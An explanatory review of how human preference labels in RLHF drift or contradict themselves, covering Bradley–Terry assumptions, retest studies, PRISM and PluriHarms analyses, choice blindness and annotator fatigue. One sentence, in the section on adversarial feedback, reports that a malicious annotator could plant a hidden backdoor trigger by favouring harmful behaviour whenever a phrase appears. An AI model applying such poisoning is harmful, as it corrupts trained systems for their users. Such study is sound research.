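# Why human feedback drifts, and whether adversarial models describe it well

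## What does it mean for human feedback to drift?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. Annotators, who may be paid contractors or ordinary users, compare the model's responses, and developers then adjust the model to write more of the kind the annotators chose. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula. For example, most people can say which of two poems they like better even if they can't define a good poem. RLHF took its present form in 2017 and became widely known with ChatGPT. Developers now combine it with other techniques, and AI models supply some of the comparisons. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

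People who label comparisons misread things, get tired, click without reading and change their minds. Some of this is drift, a systematic change over time in how people would label the same comparison, either because they have become more or less reliable or because they now want something different.

### From one choice to a trained model

A preference label records a single choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change. The person preferred the second answer. The training data would include the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but not the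 reason for the choice.

Annotators often answer on a finer scale than this. Lambert describes five-point scales that run from strongly preferring A to strongly preferring B, with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work that did not allow ties. Developers still tend to reduce the answer to A or B before training, so a hesitant choice and an emphatic one get the same label. Collection also takes time. Under a typical contract, a data vendor might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, with the first weeks spent partly on calibration.

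The next step in the classic recipe is a reward model, usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score for a response. Developers train it to score chosen responses above rejected ones. They then tune the original language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has long served for ranking sports teams. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

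P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A reward difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. When the two scores differ by 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the label agrees with the model's ranking and 1.31 if it disagrees. When they differ by 5, the penalties are 0.007 and 5.007. A wrong label on a pair that should be easy to judge therefore adds far more to the total penalty than a wrong label on a close pair.

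Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. Given the penalty for straying, the best possible tuned model and the reward determine each other, and the reward of response y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = τ log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x

Here π is the tuned model's probability of writing the response, π_ref is the probability before tuning, and τ is the strength of the penalty. When both responses answer the same prompt, the last term cancels. Developers can then put the rest into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly on the labels. This is simpler, but as Liu and colleagues point out, DPO still relies on the formula's assumptions.

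### What the usual fit takes for granted

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spelled out what one has to believe for the formula to describe annotation. Every response has a fixed true value. Each annotator sees that value through some bias of their own and picks whichever response then looks better. The differences between those biases are independent draws from one particular bell-shaped distribution, the logistic. (Swap in a Gaussian and the result is a close relative, Thurstone's model of 1927, so the exact shape of the curve is partly a matter of convenience.)

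Independence means that an error in one label carries no information about errors in the next, so an annotator is statistically the same on the two-hundredth comparison of the day as on the first. Lambert doubts this, and lists preference shift over a long run of labelling among the influences that reward modelling leaves out. Different annotators can also make the same mistakes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of annotators who must select text that satisfies certain constraints and come to prefer evasive answers as a result.

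The rewards in the formula also do not depend on time, so the probability of each choice stays fixed. Statisticians call such a process stationary. Someone who picks A over B 73% of the time, both this week and next year, is stationary but still often gives contradictory labels. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) note in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that DPO and similar methods all assume stationarity, and that real changes in preference then look like label noise. Suppose annotators favour A with probability 0.73 during the first half of collection and 0.27 during the second. The pooled data show an even split, so the fitted reward difference is zero and the reward model represents annotators as indifferent, although they had a preference in each half.

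The usual fitting method also treats annotators as interchangeable, but Liu and colleagues write that they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. Collecting more labels of the same kind may not help separate these differences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise labels alone cannot reveal the mix of preferences in a varied group. Identifying that mix requires rankings of three or more responses.

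Disagreement alone is weak evidence of how far real annotators depart from these assumptions. Casper and colleagues collected agreement rates from three early RLHF projects, some between annotators and some between annotators and researchers. The rates ranged from 63% to 77%. Even two annotators who satisfy every assumption above would agree only about 61% of the time on a pair with a reward difference of 1 (0.73² + 0.27²).

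The formula also doesn't specify where the randomness comes from. Sun and colleagues derive it by assuming that each annotator is fully predictable but that annotators differ from one another, and they note that the same formula follows if the judgement itself fluctuates. A person who sees the same pair again would repeat their answer under the first assumption, but may not under the second. An ordinary preference dataset can't distinguish the two, because doing so takes repeat labels from the same person, and annotators typically compare each response with another only once.

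### Random error, fatigue, inattentiveness and change of mind

People tend to call all four of these "noisy labels", though each should produce a different pattern in the feedback. The entries below are predictions based on what the terms mean, not measurements.

| Effect | Over time | Across annotators | Across easy and hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Steady rate | Affects everyone, independently | Mostly on close pairs |
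| Fatigue | Grows during a session, recedes after rest | Affects anyone who works long enough, each on their own clock | Spreads from close pairs to fairly easy ones |
| Inattentiveness | Can be there from the first item, with no trend | Clusters in certain people | Strikes easy and hard pairs alike |
| Change of preference | Outlasts a night's sleep; may be gradual or sudden | Common to many people if the cause is common | Follows the subject matter; can reverse an easy pair |

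The Bradley–Terry formula already accounts for random error. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives the standard interpretation, that annotators may be noisy or inconsistent, especially when the gap in reward is small. Under the formula, annotators prefer the worse response 45% of the time when the difference in reward is 0.2, and less than 5% of the time when it is 3. These errors don't trend in either direction over time, so they average out with enough labels.

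The effect of fatigue is harder to specify. In one simple model, a tired annotator perceives less of the difference between two responses. Label flips are labels that reverse the annotator's settled preference. If, for illustration, the annotator perceives only half the difference by the end of a shift, flips rise from 27% to 38% on a pair with a difference of 1, and from 5% to 18% on a pair with a difference of 3. The rate hardly changes on the closest pairs, where the annotator was already nearly guessing. A tired person might instead fall back on a shortcut, such as taking the longer answer. The errors would then all favor the same kind of answer, and collecting more labels would not correct them.

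Inattentiveness has more to do with incentives than with stamina. Casper and colleagues observe that companies often pay evaluators per example, which rewards cutting corners, and that some workers hand the job to a chatbot. If someone picks at random on one comparison in ten, half of those picks will be wrong, so about 5% of their labels flip no matter how obvious the better answer is. These lapses are easiest to detect on easy pairs, because on close pairs they are hard to tell apart from honest mistakes. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts scripted annotators, which imitate human ones, from an earlier benchmark called B-Pref. One has random preferences, and another makes "mistakes" that flip the label with a constant probability. These scripts define the two faults precisely, but they cannot show how common either is in people.

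A change of preference is different, because the annotator may be as careful as ever. Their labels this month agree with one another and with those of other annotators who have made the same change, but disagree with last month's. Son and colleagues list new information, social influence and a change in who is answering as possible causes. In the last case, the labels drift even though no individual has changed their mind.

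Pairwise labels are immune to one kind of drift, a uniform change in how strictly a rater scores. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) studies people who score an agent's behaviour in real time during control tasks, which is very different from judging chatbot answers. It assumes that a rater's standard moves over time but stays roughly constant over short intervals, so it turns the scores into comparisons only within windows of ten scores, about five seconds of feedback. This helps because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. When a rater simply becomes stricter, every score falls by about the same amount, and the shift cancels in a direct comparison. Comparisons don't protect against a rater who starts to care more about accuracy and less about charm, because that changes the differences themselves.

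Feedback can appear to drift when only the responses being compared have changed. Developers prefer to collect labels on responses from the current version of their model, as Lambert explains, so the pairs change from batch to batch. If a better model writes responses that are closer in quality, agreement will fall even though no annotator has changed. The definition of drift refers to the same comparison because a falling agreement rate across different comparisons could have many causes.

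### Three families of model

Stochastic noise models treat label flips as random events. The probability of a flip may be the same for all labels, or it may depend on the annotator or the pair being compared, but it does not change over time. Bradley–Terry is the simplest such model.

In drifting-preference models, feedback is still random, but the rewards behind it can change over time. Son and colleagues assign a time to each reward and limit only the total change in rewards, so their model allows both gradual drift and sudden jumps. In their experiments, they simulated the drift rather than measuring it in people.

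Adversarial feedback models assume the worst case. In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024), by Di, He and Gu, the rewards stay fixed and each label is first drawn at random in the usual way. An imaginary opponent then sees the pair and the label and can flip the label, up to a limit on the total number of flips. The algorithm's designer wants a guarantee that holds whatever the opponent does.

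"Adversarial" means that the designer assumes little about bad labels, and it doesn't imply that anyone gave them on purpose. A careless hour counts as corruption just as an attack does, provided the total stays within the limit. Di and colleagues did have deliberate manipulation in mind, and real sabotage is possible: Casper and colleagues describe how a malicious annotator could plant a hidden trigger by favouring harmful behaviour whenever a certain phrase appears. But in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) apply the same framework to ordinary irrationality and imperfect perception, which they assume shrink as people learn. The drawback of assuming so little is that the designer can't use the patterns in the table. Even if errors do pile up late in a shift, that information doesn't improve an algorithm built for flips that could fall anywhere.

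## How often do people contradict themselves about the same response?

The figures people usually quote for the quality of preference labels measure how often different people agree. For HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 169,000 comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022, researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time (cited in Wu, 2026, *Aligning to Illusions*). This is the lowest of the early rates that Casper and colleagues collected.

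The missing 37% could come from errors or from stable differences in opinion. If everyone shares the same preferences but each person makes mistakes on a quarter of the pairs, two people agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Two people picked at random also agree 62.5% of the time if nobody makes mistakes but opinion on each pair is firmly split three to one.

People often have good reasons to differ. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) calls plausible differences "human label variation". They arise because an item is ambiguous, people really disagree, or several answers are right. In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), much of the disagreement came from lasting tendencies of particular annotators rather than random fluctuation. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful it would be for an AI to answer each of 150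 prompts. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. Personal traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation, partly because most of it came from differences between the prompts.

### Asking the same person twice

To tell mistakes from differences in taste, researchers can give the same person the same item twice. Someone with a settled minority opinion will repeat it, while someone who was guessing often won't. Few researchers do this. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported intra-annotator agreement, which is how often a person gives the same item the same label twice.

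They then ran their own test, in which sixteen crowdworkers labelled 200 items from four language tasks, such as deciding whether a post was offensive, and labelled them again two weeks later. The workers matched their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and one another's labels 66.7% of the time. Every worker's rate of self-agreement fell between 67.5% and 81.5%, so a few very bad workers don't explain the average. Earlier annotators had disagreed strongly about these items, so the rates are probably higher on ordinary items.

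People disagree with each other on about 33% of items, which is surprisingly close to how often they contradict themselves. If they contradict themselves on about 26% of items, two copies of the same person would also disagree that often, which leaves only about 7 of the 33 percentage points for real differences of opinion.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that the two rates together would show why people disagree about an item. They expected people to differ from one another on both subjective and ambiguous items, but to contradict themselves only on the ambiguous ones. But when researchers sorted the disputed items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, their categories didn't predict the rates, and on some tasks the researchers barely agreed about the categories.

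For chatbot responses, the most direct evidence is a small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history, only one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten people judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, sampling error alone means the overall rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance. The scale also included "about the same", so some of the changes may have been to a tie rather than to the other response.

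A self-agreement rate of 68% is consistent with the Bradley–Terry model. An annotator who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time will make the same choice on 68% of repeats (0.8² + 0.2²). Leaving ties aside, about one label in five then goes against the annotator's own leaning, as the model predicts for a pair with a reward difference of 1.4.

Other judgements of the same kind of text seem steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, no rating moved by more than one point, although the annotators agreed only modestly with one another. But they were rating similarity rather than preference, and a one-point change can turn a slight preference into a tie.

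### Contradictions in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the answers annotators give are not preferences. They draw their evidence from two existing datasets in which each person scored many items. In PluriHarms, people rated prompts for harm from 0 to 100. For PRISM, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models and rate each response by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not display the number.

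To find near-repeats, Ghafouri and colleagues used a model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They kept pairs of prompts scored by the same person if the similarity between their lists was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

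Many of these pairs aren't contradictions, because the person was scoring two different responses. Nearly all the 136 PRISM pairs share a prompt, but only 65 share a response. In the other 71, one response may have been better. A robustness check in the same paper gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 55% of 43,933 pairs, probably because it includes different responses to the same prompt that participants scored side by side.

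The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. All 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these pairs Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps on its pupils. On such pairs, a rater who scores the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher is answering correctly. About 106 of the 240 comparisons counted as inconsistent appear to be correct answers of this kind.

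The remaining three pairs are a cleaner test, because the two prompts in each pair make the same request in different words. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Across 281 comparisons, people's two ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person rated two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

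| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

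In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, response and model were all the same. The two scores in each pair differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. The researchers then read each case and sorted it by the likely cause of the difference.

They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, answers that people give without holding an opinion. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. In PRISM, one person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

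Another 14 cases were constructed preferences, which are judgements people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant instead of recalling an opinion they already have. One annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer can look balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind. Four cases looked like confusion or careless reading, including scores of 47 and 1 for a response that only repeated the prompt. The last case was a real but unsettled opinion about a chatbot that agreed with a political statement.

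These 44 cases don't show how often people contradict themselves, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many exact repeats people scored alike. The 44 cases would be 88% of exact repeats if PRISM contained 50 of them, but less than 1% if it contained 5,000.

The categories also depend on the researchers' guesses about what annotators were thinking. They chose "non-attitude" when they could not imagine a preference that would explain the scores, which helps explain why all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk ended up there. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference may look identical from outside.

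The way PRISM participants scored responses may explain some of these cases. They saw up to four responses at once, and the model with the highest score continued the conversation, so they had a reason to use the slider for ranking. A participant could give the same greeting 100 next to worse replies and 10 next to better ones without contradicting themselves. In later turns, participants scored two responses from the same model, and two greetings could easily have been identical. Some of the 44 "repeats" may therefore be duplicates on one screen rather than the same response on two occasions.

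### Are inconsistent annotators more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistency pushes harm ratings in one direction, using a different measure. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided that by the variation they would expect if they grouped that person's ratings at random. A ratio well below 1 means that the person gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme, while a ratio near 1 means that the theme makes no difference.

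The half of annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. To see whether this would change decisions, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half.

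Their headline figure is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but 17 of the dataset's 150 prompts is only 11%. The headline figure may combine both counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

A bigger problem is that this ratio doesn't measure self-contradiction. Li and colleagues wrote the prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful, so two prompts on the same theme can deserve very different ratings. Someone who rates everything about self-harm at 90 gets a low ratio, while someone who distinguishes a request for help from a request for methods gets a higher one. The 13-point gap may only mean that people who judge by topic are stricter than people who judge by detail. The flipped verdicts aren't separate evidence, because a stricter group will rate more prompts above 50. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the less consistent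 annotators would produce a better reward model.

### Swapping people's choices

Wu tested the stability of preferences with a trick from psychology. In the original experiment, researchers asked people which of two faces they preferred, secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the swap, an effect known as choice blindness.

In Wu's version, 50 crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. For four of the 20 pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify that choice. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps. They missed the other 91%, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs.

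Language models sorted people's explanations by content, and Wu then had the results checked. In 21% of the swaps, people praised features of the response they had rejected. In another 34.5%, they described the response they had actually chosen, so they remembered something about it but either overlooked the mismatch or didn't mention it. In about 36%, the explanations were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". Some people could describe the swap in a questionnaire at the end, though they had never objected to one.

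The experiment shows that many people don't hold a choice firmly enough to defend it a moment later, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary labels are wrong. Participants made their choices before the swap, and a normal labelling system would have recorded those choices correctly. Wu never asked them to judge the same pair again, so the experiment gives no rate of self-agreement to compare with the 68% from the retest.

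The pairs may also have been unusually close in quality. Participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time, barely above chance, and people more easily accept a swap when both responses seem about equally good. Participants also saw only one response on the justification page, whereas Wu points out that professional platforms often keep both in view. Wu separately trained reward models on labels with simulated errors, but that experiment doesn't measure how often people make them.

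### Carelessness, noise or no fixed preference

Inattention is the simplest explanation for all these contradictions. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that annotators who pass attention checks also contradict themselves, but someone can pass a few checks and still lose focus at other times.

The three reworded pairs in PluriHarms allow a better test, because careless clicks should affect easy and hard items alike. If a lapse leaves the slider at a random position, about 64% of lapses on the Goldman Sachs prompts would create a gap of more than 30 points, since most people rated those prompts close to zero. Only 5% of people had such a gap, so people lapsed on at most about 4% of ratings (2 × 0.04 × 0.64 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, lapses could explain large gaps for no more than about 6% of people on the other two pairs, but 22% and 24% had them. Random clicking can't be the main cause of those large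 gaps, though people may still have read the technical prompts less carefully.

A more serious objection is that a better noise model could account for these errors. Developers could estimate each annotator's reliability and each item's difficulty, and give less weight to labels that carry little information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, and that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning. They answer that different failures need different remedies, so developers should leave out non-attitudes, for example, but fix the instructions or the interface if those are confusing people.

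The noise model describes non-attitudes well when labels are pairwise. If someone has no preference between two greetings, Bradley–Terry gives both the same reward and correctly predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either. But without repeat labels, developers can't tell which choices were random, whichever model they use.

Constructed preferences are harder to treat as random, because what shapes them isn't random. In experiments that Ghafouri and colleagues review, people preferred one option when choosing directly but scored the other higher. People also responded differently to "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate", which mean the same thing. If the wording of a question affects what comes to mind, it will push many readers in the same direction.

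### Errors that point the same way

These errors affect the average more when they mostly go in the same direction, as the reworded prompts show. On the question about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the two averages were only about 1 point apart because the increases and decreases nearly cancelled. On the reactor question, a similar share of people changed their rating by that much, but the averages were 15 points apart. More annotators would make the average for each wording more precise but wouldn't close that gap.

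One pair of prompts is weak evidence for a general effect. Some readers may also have read the second reactor prompt, which mentioned maximizing power output, as an engineering question rather than a plan for sabotage. In a follow-up survey of 15 people, Ghafouri and colleagues found a statistically significant shift on one of two reworded pairs.

If individual ratings vary randomly by about 20 points, the average of 100 independent ratings varies by only about 2, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. Averaging more ratings doesn't reduce a bias that shifts them all equally.

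Preference labels work the same way. Suppose annotators would slightly prefer response B, by a reward difference of 0.5, but the instructions shift the difference by 1 towards A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they will choose A 62% of the time. The majority of 20 labels could still favour either response, but a reward model trained on 20,000 will almost certainly rank A above B, and the extra labels will make this wrong ranking look more certain.

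## Do labels get worse as annotators tire, or better as they learn?

Annotators who have been labelling for weeks may be tired or bored, but they have also had practice. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, an early overview, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues expected fatigue to make later answers worse and repetition to give people experience, but they knew of no study that had measured fatigue in human feedback for reinforcement learning. Most of the evidence still comes from other labelling tasks, such as judging the mood of tweets or naming what is in a picture.

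Picture labels can be right or wrong, so researchers can count mistakes over time. For judgements without right answers, researchers usually track how often annotators agree, which is harder to interpret. Agreement can fall because annotators stop paying attention, or because each one gradually settles on slightly different rules.

### Falling agreement on Setswana tweets

The steepest decline comes from a project on Setswana, a language of southern Africa. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students, all native speakers, labelled tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After practising on 65 tweets, each student labelled the same seven batches of 500, and the software recorded the time of every label.

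Agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than random labelling would produce. With five labels to choose from, two students would have agreed on about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end. More than half of the fall came between the fourth batch (0.82) and the fifth (0.64). Muhammad and colleagues had earlier seen agreement fall across batches in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, but did not investigate why.

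The students also began to give the same label more times in a row. The average run rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most clearly for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of labelling on autopilot.

Longer runs of the same label are weak evidence that an annotator has stopped reading the tweets, because run length also depends on how often the annotator uses each label. The finished dataset is about 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive. If tweets arrive in random order, an attentive annotator who uses the labels in those proportions will average runs of 1.6 tweets. An equally attentive annotator who labels 60% of tweets neutral, 33% negative and 7% positive will average 1.9. The two students may have started to favour one label while still reading every tweet.

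Faster labeling doesn't explain the decline. The typical time between labels dropped from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the biggest speed-up came between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. The students also spent about as long on tweets they agreed about as on tweets they disagreed about. Longer tweets didn't produce noticeably less agreement either, although length is a poor guide to how ambiguous a tweet's mood is.

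### Exams, gaps and near-perfect agreement

The decline coincided with a busier part of the university calendar. The students labelled the first three batches in March, during normal lectures. They labelled the fifth in mid-April, amid end-of-quarter tests and deadlines, and the seventh overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. If the students were tired, this may have been due more to their studies than to labelling tweets.

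They also drifted apart in their schedules. In the first two batches, all three typically labelled a given tweet within a day. In the seventh, the average gap between the first and last label was more than 20 days. Agreement varied strongly with this gap:

| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
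| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues found that agreement drops to 0.80 once two people label a tweet more than a minute apart, and is still 0.80 when they label it several hours apart. They suggest that people who label at the same moment have similar energy levels and read borderline cases similarly. But people's energy and standards don't usually change within minutes and then hold steady for the rest of the day. The figure for gaps of 1 to 60 minutes comes from only 120 tweets, though.

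The labels may not have been independent. Three people labeled the same tweet within a minute of one another 901 times, so they must have been moving through the list almost in step. They could not see one another's labels in the software, but they may have been sitting together and talking. A kappa of 0.98 means that two students agreed on about 98% of these tweets. In the retest by Abercrombie and colleagues, people matched their own earlier labels only 74% of the time, although those items were unusually contentious.

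If the students did confer, early agreement was artificially high and the decline looks worse than it was. If they labelled two-thirds of a batch within a minute of one another and the rest within a day, the rates in the table would give an overall agreement of 0.92, the same as in the first batch. Agreement would be 0.65, close to the figures for the fifth and seventh batches, if they labelled every tweet more than a day apart.

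Timing could therefore produce most of the decline without any fatigue. But many of the widely spaced labels come from the late batches, when the students may also have been tired, so fatigue could partly explain the low agreement on those tweets. Comparing short and long gaps within the same batch would help separate the two effects.

### Accuracy over 200 pictures

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) designed AI systems that decide when to pass a case to a human. To test these systems, they searched the CIFAR-10H dataset for realistic examples of people whose accuracy changes. For that dataset, 2,571 crowdworkers each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck. The workers were right 94.9% of the time.

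Mou and colleagues compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 pictures with their accuracy on the last 100. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 workers (0.7%), half of whom had failed the dataset's attention checks. Even if every worker had a constant accuracy of 95%, chance alone would produce one or two falls of that size. Mou and colleagues don't report how many workers improved by as much, or the average change across all workers.

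They picked three of the 18 as models for simulated experts:

- Annotator 454 was almost perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply.
- Annotator 1004 fell to about 15% accuracy around pictures 100 to 120, barely better than guessing among ten categories, and then recovered completely.
- Annotator 54 improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered.

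These curves show that people can change a lot within a session, but they don't show what is typical, because Mou and colleagues chose these annotators for their drift. Only the last of the three changes at all gently. The first looks more like someone giving up than slowly tiring, and the second looks like a temporary lapse.

Two hundred easy pictures are also a light load compared with a working day. For longer stretches, Mou and colleagues cite a radiology study by Vosshenrich and colleagues (2021), which compared 117,402 draft reports by trainee radiologists with the final versions that senior staff had reviewed. The drafts matched the final versions less closely as the day went on, except for a recovery around midday that became weaker towards the end of the week.

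Recovery after a break is consistent with fatigue. But a draft can differ from the final version without containing a diagnostic error, and case difficulty may change during the day. Mou and colleagues also exaggerated these swings for their simulations, so that their simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. They describe the result as a stress test, not an estimate of how real radiologists perform.

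### Annotators who practise

Researchers can check whether annotators learn by giving them the same items at the start and end of a project. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to identify 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the others were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and the original 30 again in the last week.

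By the end, annotators took an average of 5.9 minutes per dialogue, down from 6.6, and were more certain of their answers. The experts listed more possible consequences of giving in to the influence (3.3 per dialogue, up from 2.3), while the other participants listed about as many as before. Agreement between annotators rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, which could easily be chance.

People also found the work harder. Their average score on a standard workload questionnaire rose by about a fifth, and they rated their own performance lower. Learning and strain can evidently increase together, so label quality could stay flat because learning raises it while strain lowers it.

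Some of the labels changed in a consistent direction. The total number of technique labels was almost the same in both rounds (1,821 and 1,816), but for a typical technique people kept only 65% of the labels they had given the first time. In the second round they used "labeling" 46% more often and "liking" 25% less often, and in 15 cases they replaced "liking" with "labeling". Markiewicz and colleagues believe that people were replacing vague categories with more specific ones. Someone who saw only the labels could not tell whether this was learning or a new habit.

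To test whether the later labels were better, the researchers used labelled examples from each round to teach language models the task, then compared the models' answers with the labels from the middle two weeks. With 30 labelled examples in the prompt, the average overlap (where 1 means identical labels) was 0.521 when the examples came from the first round and 0.536 when they came from the last.

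This small gain may not come from practice, because the researchers held a session after the first round to answer questions and clear up misunderstandings. The last-round labels might also match the middle ones better because the annotators had settled into the same conventions, whether or not those conventions were right.

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata et al., 2017) found that the quality of crowdworkers' labels was stable over long periods, which is important evidence against the idea that repetitive work inevitably wears people down. But people who stay in a job for a long time may be the ones who do it well and don't mind it, so their stability is weaker evidence about someone on a fixed contract who would rather stop.

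### Rating the same texts again

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had three people rate 1,000 texts from 0 (completely objective) to 100 (completely subjective). Four months later, two of them rated 250 of the texts again. The correlation between their ratings of those 250 texts rose from at most 0.24 to 0.68, though this may be weaker evidence of improvement than it looks.

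Most of that rise probably reflects how the researchers chose the texts. They included 220 of the 250 because one annotator's rating had been more than 50 points away from the average of the other two. Part of such a large gap is usually due to chance, so the gap tends to shrink on a second rating even if nobody has learned anything. Across all 1,000 texts, the same two people's original ratings had a correlation of 0.63, so their second ratings brought the disputed texts back to roughly their usual level of agreement.

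*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) includes a better check for drift. The paper studies how the phrase "rather than" has spread through papers on language processing. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying, legitimate or unsure, in two batches on different days. They saw the items in random order, so a change over time was unlikely to come from the items themselves. Each batch also repeated 40 of its early items later on, without telling the annotators.

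The two annotators gave the same label to 76% and 84% of these repeats. Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". The first annotator changed three items to "annoying" and four away from it, while the second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it. Their labels were unstable, but neither annotator clearly became harsher or more lenient within a batch.

The labels changed between batches. The second annotator found 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10% in the second, with no trend within either batch. The first annotator's rate for these papers was about 12% in both batches. In a later session with new items, the first annotator's rate rose to 18% and the second annotator's fell to 5%.

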